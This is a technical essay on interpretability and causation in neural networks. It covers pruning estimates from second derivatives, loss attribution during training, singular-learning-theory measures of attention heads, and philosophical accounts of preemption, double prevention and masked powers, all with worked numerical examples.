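Derivatives can also predict the effect of removing a weight. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, wanted to shrink networks by deleting the weights that mattered least, and testing every deletion would have taken too long. They approximated the training error E near its current value. If weight i changes by δᵢ,

change in E = Σ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ + higher-order terms

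where gᵢ is a first derivative of E, the h's are second derivatives, and the third sum covers pairs of different weights. Three assumptions leave only the second sum:

- Training has reached a local minimum, so every gᵢ is zero.
- The costs of deleting several weights simply add up, so the terms for pairs can be dropped.
- The error is nearly quadratic, so the higher-order terms can be dropped.

Deleting a weight w changes it by −w, so

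cost of deleting w ≈ ½ h w²

Removing a weight of 0.5 with curvature 0.08 would raise the loss by ½ × 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.01. Removing a weight of 0.1 with curvature 4 would raise it by ½ × 4 × 0.01 = 0.02, twice as much, although the weight is a fifth of the size. At a minimum of the loss, the first derivatives are all zero when averaged over the training data, so a formula like that of attribution patching would give every weight an effect of zero.

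Le Cun and his coauthors tested the estimate on a network with 2,578 adjustable parameters that recognised handwritten digits. The predicted and actual increases in error agreed well until they had deleted about 800 parameters, or 30%. After that, higher-order terms and interactions between parameters became too large to ignore. Deleting the parameters with the smallest estimated effect on error first still increased the error much less than deleting the smallest parameters first.

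Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, object to the second assumption. They found large interactions between weights in every network they examined. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the full matrix H of second derivatives of E and lets the remaining weights adjust after a deletion:

cost of deleting w ≈ w² / (2[H⁻¹]_ww)

Suppose a network should output x₁ + x₂ and does so with two weights of 1. Both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and E is the average squared error. The curvature of E with respect to each weight is 2, so Optimal Brain Damage correctly estimates that deleting either one raises E by 1. It estimates that deleting both raises E by 2, but the true increase is 3.8 because the inputs tend to rise and fall together. If we delete one weight and let the other grow to 1.9, E rises by only 0.19, as Optimal Brain Surgeon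 predicts. The figure of 1 measures the effect of deleting the weight from this network as it is, while 0.19 measures the effect after the remaining weight is readjusted.

Interactions can also lead to deleting the wrong weight. Hassibi and Stork trained a nine-weight network on XOR, where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Optimal Brain Damage chose a weight whose removal left the network unable to solve the problem, even after retraining. Optimal Brain Surgeon chose a different weight and adjusted the rest, and the network still made no errors.

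The two-neuron network breaks the third assumption. Small changes to the weight from A to B leave B off for every input, so at the trained weights, the error's derivatives of every order with respect to that weight are zero. An estimate based on them therefore predicts that deleting the weight won't change the error. But deleting it switches B on and doubles y for every positive x. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average squared error rises from 0 to 0.33. This increase can be calculated from the same trained weights with simple algebra.

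### Contributions in an image classifier

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) calculate contributions and then test them by manipulation. They use their method, CODEC, to look for groups of hidden neurons that act together. They applied it mainly to ResNet-50, an image classifier whose neurons are grouped into channels. The neurons in a channel all respond to the same pattern, each at a different place in the image.

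For each of 50,000 images, the researchers used integrated gradients to calculate each neuron's contribution to the logit of the model's top prediction, then added up the contributions within each channel. Contributions differ from activations because a highly active channel can lower the logit or leave it unchanged. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds data from a small number of patterns, to express the contributions as combinations of "modes". Each mode is a group of channels that tend to contribute together.

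For each of 1,000 image classes, the researchers found the mode that correlated most strongly with the class. They removed its most heavily weighted channels in one test and kept only those channels in another. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from two modes, greatly reduced the model's accuracy on black widow spiders but barely affected other classes. Across classes, channels chosen by contribution were more often necessary and sufficient for recognising the class than channels chosen by activation. The same was true in a vision transformer, but ablation worked less well there than in ResNet-50.

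Melander and colleagues describe a neuron's contribution as a direct causal measure, but their main evidence that the modes matter comes from ablation. Their tests support choosing which channels to ablate by their contributions instead of their activations. The tests don't show that a channel's calculated contribution equals the effect of removing it, because the researchers compared groups of channels by accuracy and didn't compare the two numbers for each channel.

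### Calculated interventions

A derivative is defined by what would happen if the component's activation a were slightly different:

∂m/∂a = limit, as ε shrinks to 0, of [m(x | do(a + ε)) − m(x)] / ε

The numerator is the effect of a tiny intervention. Backpropagation calculates the limit from the weights and the ordinary activations, without running the network with the changed value. Attribution patching and Optimal Brain Damage thus avoid performing interventions, but they still estimate a counterfactual. They support the modest reading of "without intervention" from the first section, but not the ambitious one.

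Some of the refinements perform interventions. When integrated gradients follows the component's own path in the two-neuron network, it runs the network with, for example, A at 0.25 while x stays at 1, a value A would never take on that input. The stepwise curvature correction does the same. Direct logit attribution is the best candidate for a method without counterfactuals, because v · d is a term in a sum that the network actually computed. Using that term to predict what would happen without the component is the only step that introduces a counterfactual.

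Derivatives from an ordinary run have an advantage over ablation because they describe the network in a state it reached by itself. A hidden pathway that stays off under small changes cannot affect these derivatives, so they also cannot show that a large change would switch it on.

Zhang and Wang call activation patching the "gold-standard" measure and treat any difference from it as error. That is reasonable when the goal is to predict the result of a patch. But the estimate of −1 for neuron A is wrong only as an estimate of the effect of removing A, since it equals A's direct contribution with the sign reversed. When an estimate and a measurement disagree, a researcher has to find out whether the estimate is inaccurate or the two numbers describe different causal facts.

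## What training shows about what a part does

The derivatives described in the previous section also drive training. At each step, gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that should lower it. A component therefore has its present form because of how changes to its weights were predicted to affect the loss. Researchers might learn its role without switching it off by finding which effects on the loss explain why training built and kept it. This inference can fail if the training record doesn't show what the component was selected to do, or if the component now does something else.

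### Loss change allocation

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, divide each change in the loss among the network's parameters (its weights and biases). For one training step,

change in loss ≈ Σ gᵢ Δθᵢ

where Δθᵢ is the change in parameter i, and gᵢ is the derivative of the loss on the whole training set. Each term is one parameter's share, and a negative share means that the parameter helped.

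Suppose the loss is θ₁² + 5θ₂², and training starts from θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0.2. Both derivatives are 2, so with a step size of 0.25 both parameters fall by 0.5. The loss falls from 1.2 to 0.7.

| | θ₁ | θ₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in parameter | −0.5 | −0.5 | |
| Share, using the starting derivative | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Share, using the average derivative | −0.75 | +0.25 | −0.5 |

The shares calculated from the starting derivatives are equal for both parameters and add up to four times the actual fall in the loss. But θ₂ overshot its best value, 0, and made the loss worse. Lan and colleagues correct for this by averaging the derivatives at the start, middle and end of the step, with the middle counting four times as much as either end. They divide the step further if necessary. In one ResNet image classifier, the uncorrected shares overstated the total fall in the loss by about 1,190%,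 while the corrected ones were accurate to within 0.04%.

The method needs no ablation, though the correction does evaluate the network at weights it never had, halfway through a step.

Lan and colleagues applied it to small networks that classify handwritten digits or photographs. In an average step, only 50% to 58% of the parameters that had any effect were helping, and most parameters alternated between helping and hurting. In the ResNet, the first and last layers raised the loss overall in ten runs. The researchers suspected that the last layer's updates lagged behind those of the other layers. When they made its updates depend on more recent gradients, the last layer helped lower the loss.

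They also froze the last layer at its random starting values, and the network trained better. This complicates the argument from history, because the frozen layer has a causal role without a selected function. Every output passes through it and the other layers adapted to it, but training never changed it.

Even exact shares depend on the order in which parameters change. Suppose the loss is 1 − ab, and a and b both go from 0 to 1. If a changes first, the loss stays at 1 until b changes, and b gets all the credit. If they change together, each gets half. A component that made a later improvement possible may therefore get no credit for it.

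*LCA*'s approach also works for groups of parameters. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) uses a successor called POLCA, which allocates changes in the loss to directions in weight space. The paper found groups of similar predictions, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence, that improved suddenly along one direction even though their total loss fell smoothly.

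### Synaptic intelligence

Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, had already used a similar sum for a practical purpose, which was to stop networks from forgetting old tasks as they learn new ones. They add up each weight's contribution over the whole of training on a task:

ω = −Σ g Δθ

The method then divides ω by the square of the total distance the weight moved, plus a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. When the network learns the next task, a penalty discourages changes to weights for which this ratio is high.

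In a simple case, ω equals the increase in loss from deleting the weight. Suppose the loss is quadratic in a single weight, with curvature h, and training moves the weight from 0 to its best value w. The loss falls by ½hw², so ω = ½hw², which is also Optimal Brain Damage's estimate of the increase from deletion. The two match because deleting the weight returns it to 0, where it started. But most weights start at random values. A weight that starts at 0.5 and stays there has ω = 0, even if deleting it would greatly increase the loss.

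In practice, synaptic intelligence uses gradients from small random batches of data, since training calculates these anyway. The same noisy gradient then determines the update and measures its benefit. In plain gradient descent with step size η, the update is −ηg, so each step adds ηg² to ω, which is never negative. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) points out that a weight's importance is then proportional to the sum of its squared updates. If η is 0.1 and noise moves a weight up by 0.1 and back down again, its importance rises by 0.2, even though the weight is back where it started. Lan and colleagues avoid this by using gradients from the whole training set, which takes much more computation.

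### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. Researchers use it to ask how far a network's weights could move without making its predictions worse. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the trained network's. For very small ε, the local learning coefficient is

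λ = −log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)]

Suppose a network has two weights, and u and v are their distances from their trained values. If the loss is u² + v², the settings with loss below ε form a disc. Halving ε halves the disc's area, so λ is 1. If the loss is (u + v)², a rise in u can cancel a fall in v, and the settings with loss below ε form a strip. Halving ε leaves 71% of the strip's area, so λ is ½. In simple cases like these, λ is half the number of independent directions in which the data constrain the weights.

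Nobody can measure such a volume directly in a large network. Researchers instead sample nearby weights by running gradient descent with added noise and a pull back towards the trained values. The estimate is

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss of the trained network)

where n is the number of data points and β controls how strongly the sampling favours a low loss.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted this to single attention heads by varying one head's weights while holding the rest of the network fixed. They could also measure the loss on one kind of text, such as computer code. They studied two-layer transformers without MLP layers and tracked each head's coefficient through training. Heads with similar curves were of the same type, such as induction heads or "multigram"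 heads, which memorise common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps.

In the second layer, multigram heads that had memorised more sequences tended to have higher coefficients, while heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction heads, had low ones. The coefficient therefore measures a head's complexity rather than its importance.

Two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on ordinary text at the end of training, but one had a much higher coefficient on code. This suggested that it specialised in the repetitions found in code. Ablation supported this prediction, since removing the head did the most harm on passages with more punctuation and special characters.

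Wang and colleagues caution that the estimate assumes the network is at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely during training. They trust the order of the heads' coefficients more than their exact values.

### Susceptibilities

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, ask how a component would respond if the training data changed slightly. They perturb the component's weights at random and measure how much the overall loss rises on average. The susceptibility is the rate at which this average would change as some other kind of data, or a single token in its context, became more common in training. They don't have to retrain the network to find it, because it can also be written as a covariance. For a single token, this is roughly

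susceptibility = −Cov(rise in overall loss, loss on the token − overall loss)

taken over the random changes to the weights.

Suppose there are two equally likely changes to a head's weights. One raises the overall loss by 0.01 and the loss on a particular token by 0.10, and the other raises them by 0.03 and 0.30. The covariance is 0.0009, so the susceptibility is −0.0009. A negative value suggests that the head supports this prediction, because changes that damage the model generally also damage the prediction. A positive value suggests that the head suppresses it. (In practice, Baker and colleagues compare each value with the head's average over many tokens.)

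The strongest pattern in the susceptibilities of a 3-million-parameter model's 16 heads explained 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It mostly reflected where words begin and end. The second pattern explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others. The same separation appeared in all four independently trained models.

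This is a good result for a method that had no information about what any head did, although the researchers could recognise the circuit only because earlier work had identified its heads. Susceptibilities had almost no correlation with the change in loss after ablation. Baker and colleagues take this to mean that susceptibilities add new information, but it also means that they can't replace measurements of ablation's effects.

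Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) later applied the method to a somewhat larger model, Pythia-14M, in *Towards Spectroscopy*. They grouped tokens by their susceptibilities and found 510 interpretable clusters, including clusters for grammatical patterns and mathematical notation. Half of them matched features that sparse autoencoders had found.

### Perturbing weights is an intervention

Local learning coefficients and susceptibilities both require running the network with altered weights, which is a form of intervention. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, show that changing a component's weights has exactly the same effect on the prediction as keeping the original weights and patching in the output that the changed weights would have produced.

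Perturbing weights can also put a model in an unnatural state. In Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, Ji and colleagues found that the usual sampling method moved weights by several times their typical size, enough to change the model's predictions. They therefore restricted their own perturbations to a region where the predictions barely changed.

They then compared these measurements with ablation for all 144 attention heads and MLP layers, at 154 points in training, on the task of predicting closing brackets. At the end of training, an estimate of the local learning coefficient ranked the components much as ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On natural text containing brackets, the correlation was only 0.16.

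To follow changes during training, researchers measured how steeply the model's predictions changed as each component's weights moved. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in this steepness had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the component's ablation effect. But the correlation was almost as high, 0.50, when they replaced the component's own ablation effect with the median for the whole model. Most of the agreement therefore reflects a trend that all the components share, so it is weak evidence about any one of them.

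Another measure did much better, with a median correlation of 0.97. It records how strongly the predictions respond when a component's output becomes slightly larger or smaller. This is close to a partial ablation, so the high correlation is not surprising.

Ji and colleagues' results for eight first-layer heads show another limit. Removing all eight together did far more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. Changes in the heads' total steepness correlated with changes in this sum (0.71), but hardly at all with changes in the damage from removing all eight (0.03). The measure therefore misses the joint effect of redundant components, as ablating them one at a time does.

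### How induction heads form

Induction heads continue repeated sequences, with the help of an earlier head that attends to the previous token. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes how they develop in the kind of small model that Wang and colleagues studied. The model learns common pairs of tokens in the first stage and longer patterns in the second. Heads that attend to the previous token begin to form in the third stage, and induction heads in the fourth. Researchers have not identified the main change in the fifth.

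Previous-token heads form before induction heads, which fits the mechanism because an induction head needs a previous-token head's output. But gradient descent adjusts weights only to reduce the current loss, so previous-token heads must have lowered the loss in some other way before the circuit existed. Wang and colleagues report that after 8,500 training steps, the heads that later became previous-token and induction heads were helping to predict simple multigrams.

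The order of events also doesn't establish that the induction circuit exists because it predicts repeated sequences. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tested this by changing the training data. They used the second susceptibility pattern to choose tokens associated with induction, then made these tokens count for more or less in training. The circuit formed sooner when the tokens counted for more, and later or not at all when they counted for less.

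This is strong evidence about the circuit's selected function, and it came from an intervention on training. The claim that training built a circuit because the circuit predicts repeats is a causal claim about training. A researcher who avoids experiments on the finished network may therefore still need experiments on training to establish why a circuit formed.

### Selected effects and causal roles

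The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and if Z results from X's being there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed this idea into selected-effects theories, which introduced the notion of a selected function. Robert Cummins proposed instead in 1975 that a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it, regardless of the part's history.

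These accounts disagree about a network whose random weights happen to match a trained network's. Each component has the same causal-role function in both networks, but only the trained network's components have selected functions. A researcher who wants to know how the network works now is asking about causal roles, so selected functions matter mainly as evidence of those roles.

Unlike Cummins's account, selected functions let a researcher say that a component is malfunctioning, because a component can fail to perform its selected function. On Cummins's account, a component that helps cause an error has the function of contributing to the network's capacity for that error, unless the researcher has a reason to explain some other capacity instead.

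Whether gradient descent is a form of selection is also debatable. Justin Garson extended selected-effects theory to learning, so that a synapse can acquire a function if its activity helps it survive when other synapses in the same population are lost. Gradient descent calculates which small change to a weight should lower the loss and changes the weight in that direction. It does not usually produce rival versions of the weight and keep the better one. In the two-parameter example, θ₂ moved because a small move would have lowered the loss, but the actual move raised it. Wright's condition fits gradient descent more easily, since it requires only that a component's effects explain why it is there.

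Several effects can also explain a component's history equally well. Wang and Murfet trained transformers to classify strings of brackets, using data that two algorithms classify perfectly. One checks that the brackets are properly nested, and the other checks that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The algorithms give different answers for ")(", but the same answers for everything in the training data. A component that helped with this task lowered the training loss by the same amount whether we describe it as checking nesting or checking for equal numbers, so the loss doesn't determine which of the two training built it to do.

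### When the history gives the wrong role

Training can leave a component in place after it stops being useful. Plain gradient descent doesn't change a neuron that is always off, like B in the two-neuron network, so the neuron's presence after training is no evidence that it does anything.

But many training methods include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If decay removes 0.1% of each weight per step and no gradient restores B's weights, they fall to 0.7% of their original size after 5,000 steps. Finding B at full strength after such training would suggest that it was useful until recently, perhaps because dropout sometimes switched A off.

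Once training with weight decay has settled, the gradient balances the decay for every weight, so shrinking any non-zero weight slightly would raise the loss. A weight's survival is therefore evidence that it is currently useful. But this balance applies only to weights that training adjusts directly. Training doesn't adjust virtual weights directly, so one can be large because other connections that use the same matrices are useful. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a small model in which the strongest direct connection from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

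Training can also give an existing component a new role. After 8,500 steps, one first-layer head in Wang and colleagues' model helped predict various common sequences. By the end of training, removing it mainly harmed the prediction of closing brackets. Summing the head's contributions over all of training would have mixed the two roles.

Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 1994 that a trait's function depends only on recent selection. This gives a better answer for the first-layer head, because its function then depends on what it was doing in the last part of training. But the researcher still has to find out when the head's role changed and what its new role was. Wang and colleagues first suspected a change because the head's local learning coefficient fell when measured on text that a one-layer model had generated, which contains only simple patterns. They established the new role by ablating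 the first-layer multigram heads and passing the change only to a second-layer head that matches brackets. This made the model worse at closing nested brackets, starting at the point in training when they had expected the role to change.

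## Philosophical accounts of causation as intrinsic to a process

A component's training history can explain why it exists, but it doesn't settle what the component did in a particular run. Some philosophers hold the intrinsicness thesis, that what causes what within a process depends only on the process's own character and the laws of nature. If the thesis holds for neural networks, a component that produced an output did so whether or not a backup would have taken its place, so a removal effect of zero isn't evidence that the component played no part. The philosophers who developed the thesis wrote about examples such as thrown rocks and forest fires. *Slaying the Hydra* has applied one of their stock cases to attention heads, but any further application to networks is an extrapolation.

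### Preemption and quasi-dependence

The simplest counterfactual theory equates causation with counterfactual dependence. Preemption is the standard counterexample. Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* illustrates it with idealised neurons that either fire or stay silent. Neurons a and c fire at the same moment. Neuron c stimulates d, and d stimulates e, so e fires. A second route runs from a through b to e, but c inhibits b, so b stays silent. If c had not fired, b would have, and e would have fired anyway. So e does not depend on c, although c clearly caused it.

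Lewis's 1973 theory handles this with chains of dependence. If d had not fired and everything else at that moment had stayed the same, b would still have been silent and e would not have fired, so e depends on d. Because d in turn depends on c, a chain links c to e, and Lewis counts c as a cause of e. No such chain runs from a to e, because b never fired.

Chains also work for the two-neuron network (A = ReLU(x), B = ReLU(x − 2A), y = A + B). The signal from A to y corresponds to d, and path patching has already shown that y depends on that signal.

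Chains of dependence fail to explain the example of Suzy and Billy, the rock-throwers from the first section. If Suzy's rock had vanished at any point in its flight, Billy's would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so the shattering doesn't depend on any stage of her rock's flight. One could reply that a later shattering would have been a different event, but Hall answers with an example that he credits to Steve Yablo. Billy throws a "Smart Rock" with an onboard computer that will make sure the bottle shatters exactly when and how it actually does. Suzy's aim is good, so the Smart Rock never has to act, and her throw is still a cause even though it makes no difference to the timing.

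Lewis proposed another solution in 1986. If Billy were absent, Suzy's rock would follow the same course, and the shattering would depend on her throw. Lewis argued that if two processes are alike in themselves and obey the same laws, either both are causal or neither is. "The surroundings, and even other events in the region, are irrelevant", he wrote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* explains that Lewis called this quasi-dependence because the original process counts as causal by resembling one in which the effect depends on the cause.

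The same comparison is easy to make in the two-neuron network. Delete the connection from x to B. At x = 1, A is still 1 and y is still 1, but now removing A takes y to 0. Every weight and value on the path from x through A to y is the same in both networks, so by Lewis's reasoning A causes y in both. (This treats the weights on the path as part of the process and the rules of arithmetic as the laws.)

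Hall thinks Lewis's wording is too loose. If someone lights a fuse and a bomb then explodes, those two events alone don't settle whether the first caused the second, because the fuse may not have been connected to the bomb. Hall instead considers an event together with all its causes back to some earlier time. If another set of events matches this one intrinsically, under the same laws, the events corresponding to the causes must also be causes. Even then, the match can't be perfect in Suzy's case, because the gravity of Billy's rock slightly alters the path of hers, and Hall leaves open how close a match has to be. Networks avoid this difficulty when the backup is silent, because deleting it changes no number on the path.

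Preemption doesn't prove the intrinsicness thesis, however. Hall and Paul (2013), in *Metaphysically Reductive Causation*, describe a rival treatment by Christopher Hitchcock, in which C causes E if E depends on C along some path when we hold suitable variables off that path at their actual values. In Hall's diagram, e depends on c when we hold b silent. Hitchcock's treatment gives the right answer using only facts about what would happen under interventions, so an interventionist such as Woodward can accept it.

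### Production without dependence, and dependence without production

Double prevention is a more serious difficulty for the thesis. In such cases, an effect depends on an event that only stopped something else from preventing the effect. In Hall's example, Billy is escorting Suzy's bomber and destroys an enemy fighter, hundreds of miles away from her, that would have shot her down. Suzy bombs her target, unaware of the danger. If Billy had not fired, the bombing would not have happened.

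A small network can have the same structure:

P = ReLU(x)

G = ReLU(x)

S = ReLU(x − 2G)

y = P − S

At x = 1, P and G are both 1, S is 0, and y is 1. P corresponds to Suzy, S to the enemy fighter and G to Billy. If we remove G, S rises to 1 and y falls to 0. The table compares this network with the earlier one at x = 1.

| Network | Neuron | Direct contribution to y | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
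| Preemption | A | 1 | 0 |
| Preemption | B | 0 | 0 |
| Double prevention | P | 1 | 1 |
| Double prevention | G | 0 | 1 |
| Double prevention | S | 0 | 0 |

A supplies the output although the output doesn't depend on it. The output does depend on G, which supplies none of it.

If dependence is enough for causation, Billy's shot was a cause of the bombing. Hall argues that this conclusion conflicts with three principles that philosophers need for cases like Suzy and the bottle. One is that a continuous chain of events connects a cause to its effect. No such chain connects the place where Billy fired to Suzy's plane, and the enemy's failure to arrive isn't an event that travelled there.

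The example also threatens the intrinsicness thesis itself. If the enemy pilot was waiting for orders and his base would have sent him after Suzy, the bombing depends on the shot. If the base would instead have called him home, the shot, the flight and the bombing are exactly the same, but the bombing no longer depends on the shot. Saving the thesis would require counting the intentions of officers at a distant base among the causes of the bombing, which Hall finds ridiculous.

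The same argument applies to the network if we change S's output weight from −1 to 0, so that y = P. No activation changes on any input, because S is always off in both versions. But removing G now has no effect on y. We therefore can't tell from recordings of ordinary activations whether y depends on G, although we can tell from the weights.

The remaining principle is transitivity: if one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first causes the third. Billy sees Suzy about to throw a rock at a window, runs to stop her, and trips. The window's breaking depends on his trip, and his trip depends on his running. If dependence is causation and causation is transitive, Billy's running was a cause of the window's breaking, even though he ran to prevent it.

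Hall concludes that the word "cause" covers two relations, dependence and production, and he divides five theses between them.

| Thesis | Claim | Relation it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | A cause of a cause of E is a cause of E | Production |
| Locality | A continuous chain of events connects cause and effect | Production |
| Intrinsicness | A process's own character and the laws fix its causal structure | Production |
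| Dependence | Counterfactual dependence between distinct events is enough for causation | Dependence |
| Omissions | An event's failure to occur can be a cause or an effect | Dependence |

He admits he has no positive argument for dividing the theses exactly this way and adopts the division as a working hypothesis. The conflicts he describes show that the five theses can't all be true of one relation, but they are also compatible with a messier division.

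### How to identify a producer

Hall also offers a tentative definition of production. Call a set of events at one time sufficient for a later effect if the effect would have occurred had they been the only events at that time. The set is minimally sufficient if no smaller part of it is also sufficient. When there is only one such set, its members are normally the producers. (Hall adds conditions to make sure that tracing the causes step by step gives the same result.)

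In the double-prevention network, P alone is enough for y to be 1, so P is a producer and G isn't. The preemption network has two minimally sufficient sets, because either A or the signal from x to B would have been enough on its own. Hall then looks for a simpler case that contains a matching process. If we delete the signal from x to B, the path through A stays as it was in the real run, so A is a producer. If we delete A instead, B becomes 1 and gives y its value. B was 0 in the real run, so the processes don't match and B is not a producer.

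This gives the right verdict on A, but it depends on what would happen in altered networks. Unlike a removal test, it doesn't require the output to disappear when the cause is removed.

Neither relation captures the role of some parts. Hall imagines a second escort who would have shot down the enemy if Billy had missed. The bombing no longer depends on Billy's shot, and his shot still didn't produce it, but people are inclined to give him some credit. We can add a second guard to the network, G₂ = ReLU(x − 2G), and let S = ReLU(x − 2G − 2G₂). At x = 1, removing G switches on G₂, so S stays off and y stays at 1. G's removal effect and direct contribution to y are now both 0, and its role in keeping S off shows only in the −2 it contributes to S's input.

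Hall tentatively suggests holding the second escort's inaction fixed, which here means keeping G₂ at 0, so that removing G changes y to 0. But he finds this less natural when the backup is an impenetrable shield around Suzy's plane. People then hardly credit Billy, and it's unclear what holding the shield's inaction fixed would mean.

### Whether stopping a preventer is causing

Lewis eventually gave up quasi-dependence, partly because of double prevention. He counted the escort's shot as a cause, but whether it is one depends on its surroundings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to see intrinsic theories as hasty generalisations from one kind of causation. Peter Menzies defended an intrinsic theory that defines causation as the intrinsic relation that typically accompanies dependence. On his view, dependence is a fallible sign of causation. Someone who cares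 about production might regard the effect of removing a part in the same way.

In *Double Prevention and Powers*, Mumford and Anjum (2009) deny that double prevention is causation. They think causes work by exercising powers, which they represent as arrows with a direction and a strength. Sunshine and a radiator push a room's temperature up, a draught pushes it down, and the temperature changes according to the total. An absent thing has no powers, so on their view, when a plant dies for lack of water, the dry air kills it by drawing moisture from its leaves, which the water had previously counteracted. People mention the missing water because it explains why the plant died at that time, but the water's absence did not cause the death.

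This picture resembles direct logit attribution, where contributions can also be positive or negative. It would also explain why removing a component that subtracts 5 raises the score by 5, because the remaining components were already pushing the score up. Unlike those contributions, powers needn't combine by simple addition. Mumford and Anjum give the example of two drugs that are each beneficial alone but harmful together.

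Their argument does not fully support their conclusion. They concede that people have no firm intuitions about whether double prevention is causation, and argue instead that counting it as causation has odd consequences, such as action at a distance. But ordinary examples suggest that double prevention can be causation. Pulling a gun's trigger fires the gun by moving a catch that was holding back a spring, so if stopping a preventer is never causation, pulling the trigger does not cause the gun to fire.

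Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, thinks that whether double prevention is causation depends on whether the preventer was already at work. The catch was already holding the spring back when the trigger moved it, which Skow calls interrupting and counts as causation. Billy shot down the enemy fighter before it had begun to hinder Suzy, which Skow calls blocking and does not count as causation. Interrupting also occurs in the bacterium *E. coli*, where lactose switches on certain genes by disabling a protein that was repressing them.

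Skow argues that Hall's objections apply only to blocking. The catch touches the spring, so there is no action at a distance, and the catch's ceasing to push is a change, not a mere absence. He admits that his argument about distance is not a proof, but his examples show that one can keep an intrinsic account of production without denying that triggers fire guns.

His distinction is less clear in a network. G keeps S from ever switching on, which looks like blocking. Suppose instead that S had written −1 to the residual stream and a later component had cancelled it by adding 1. That would be closer to interrupting, and the later component would make a direct contribution of 1, whereas G makes none. But a forward pass calculates each value once, in a fixed order, so there is no period during which S lowers the final output.

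### Contributions and differences

Disagreements about whether something is a cause can also come from asking about different effects. McDonnell's *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* distinguishes making any difference to how an event occurs from making the particular difference that matters in some context. If eight members of a firing squad shoot a prisoner, and each shot would have been fatal alone, then each member makes a contribution, since each bullet leaves its own hole. No single member makes the difference between the prisoner living and dying, though the squad as a whole does.

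The liberal notion counts a great many things as contributions. For example, a dog barking nearby makes a window vibrate slightly and so contributes to exactly how the window breaks when a rock hits it. McDonnell argues that philosophers often set out to analyse contributions and then reject a theory because it counts contributions that nobody cares about. He does not say which notion should be called "causation".

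Interpretability researchers face a similar choice when they pick an output to measure. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the gap between the top two tokens' scores, and the rest of the network adds −1 in total. The gap is 5. Removing either head reduces it to 2 and leaves the prediction unchanged, while removing both reduces it to −1 and reverses the prediction. Each head therefore makes a difference to the gap, but only the two together make a difference to which token the model predicts.

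McDonnell's distinction concerns which change in the effect we ask about, whereas Hall's concerns how the cause is connected to the effect. Removing A from the two-neuron network leaves y at exactly 1, so A makes no difference to y however finely we measure it, even though A's direct contribution is 1. G makes a difference without contributing directly.

### Powers that a test can miss

If components have causal powers, an experiment may fail to reveal a power that is there. The obvious way to test for a power is to check a conditional, such as whether a glass would break if struck. In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin described a device, the electro-fink, that defeats such tests by changing the power when it is tested. By the conditional test, a wire is live if current would flow from it into a conductor that touched it. If a device makes a live wire go dead as soon as anything touches it,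 the wire always fails the test, even though it was live until then. A device that works in reverse can make a dead wire live on contact, so that it passes.

Lewis replied in 1997 that a power rests on some intrinsic property of the thing that has it, so the test should ask what would happen if the thing kept that property throughout. The live wire then passes the test, because the test assumes that nothing cuts the current. Alexander Bird pointed out in 1998 that this doesn't cover every case. If someone who swallows a poison has taken an antidote, the poison keeps all its intrinsic properties, but the person survives. Philosophers call such an obstacle a mask, because it prevents the power's effect but leaves the power intact.

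Neuron B in the two-neuron network has a masked power. Its weights would let it pass x on to y, but A always cancels its input, so B never does this in an ordinary run. Removing A also removes the mask, so the output survives. Self-repair in language models may often involve such masked powers. Integrated information theory goes further and includes inactive parts in a system's causal structure.

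A power that rests only on a trained network's weights can't be finkish, because running the network doesn't change them, but a power that also rests on an attention pattern can be. Suppose a head is attending to "fox" and copying it. A researcher tests this by changing "fox" to "dog". If the change makes the head attend elsewhere, it won't copy "dog", and she may wrongly conclude that it wasn't copying the word at that position. Lewis's reply corresponds to holding the attention pattern at its ordinary value, as Elhage and colleagues did when they tested which paths mattered. This would not help with B, because its weights stay the same throughout. To test B, she has to remove the mask or work out from the weights what B would do without it.

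### How far an intrinsic reading of a network can go

Additive paths in a transformer are the best candidates for production. A head's output is intrinsic to its path and stays a separate term in the residual stream, even if there is a backup elsewhere. But the term's effect on the logits is not intrinsic to that path, because rescaling makes it depend on the rest of the stream. In the earlier example with three components, removing the MLP layer would raise the head's contribution from 0.4 to 0.67, although the head would write the same vector.

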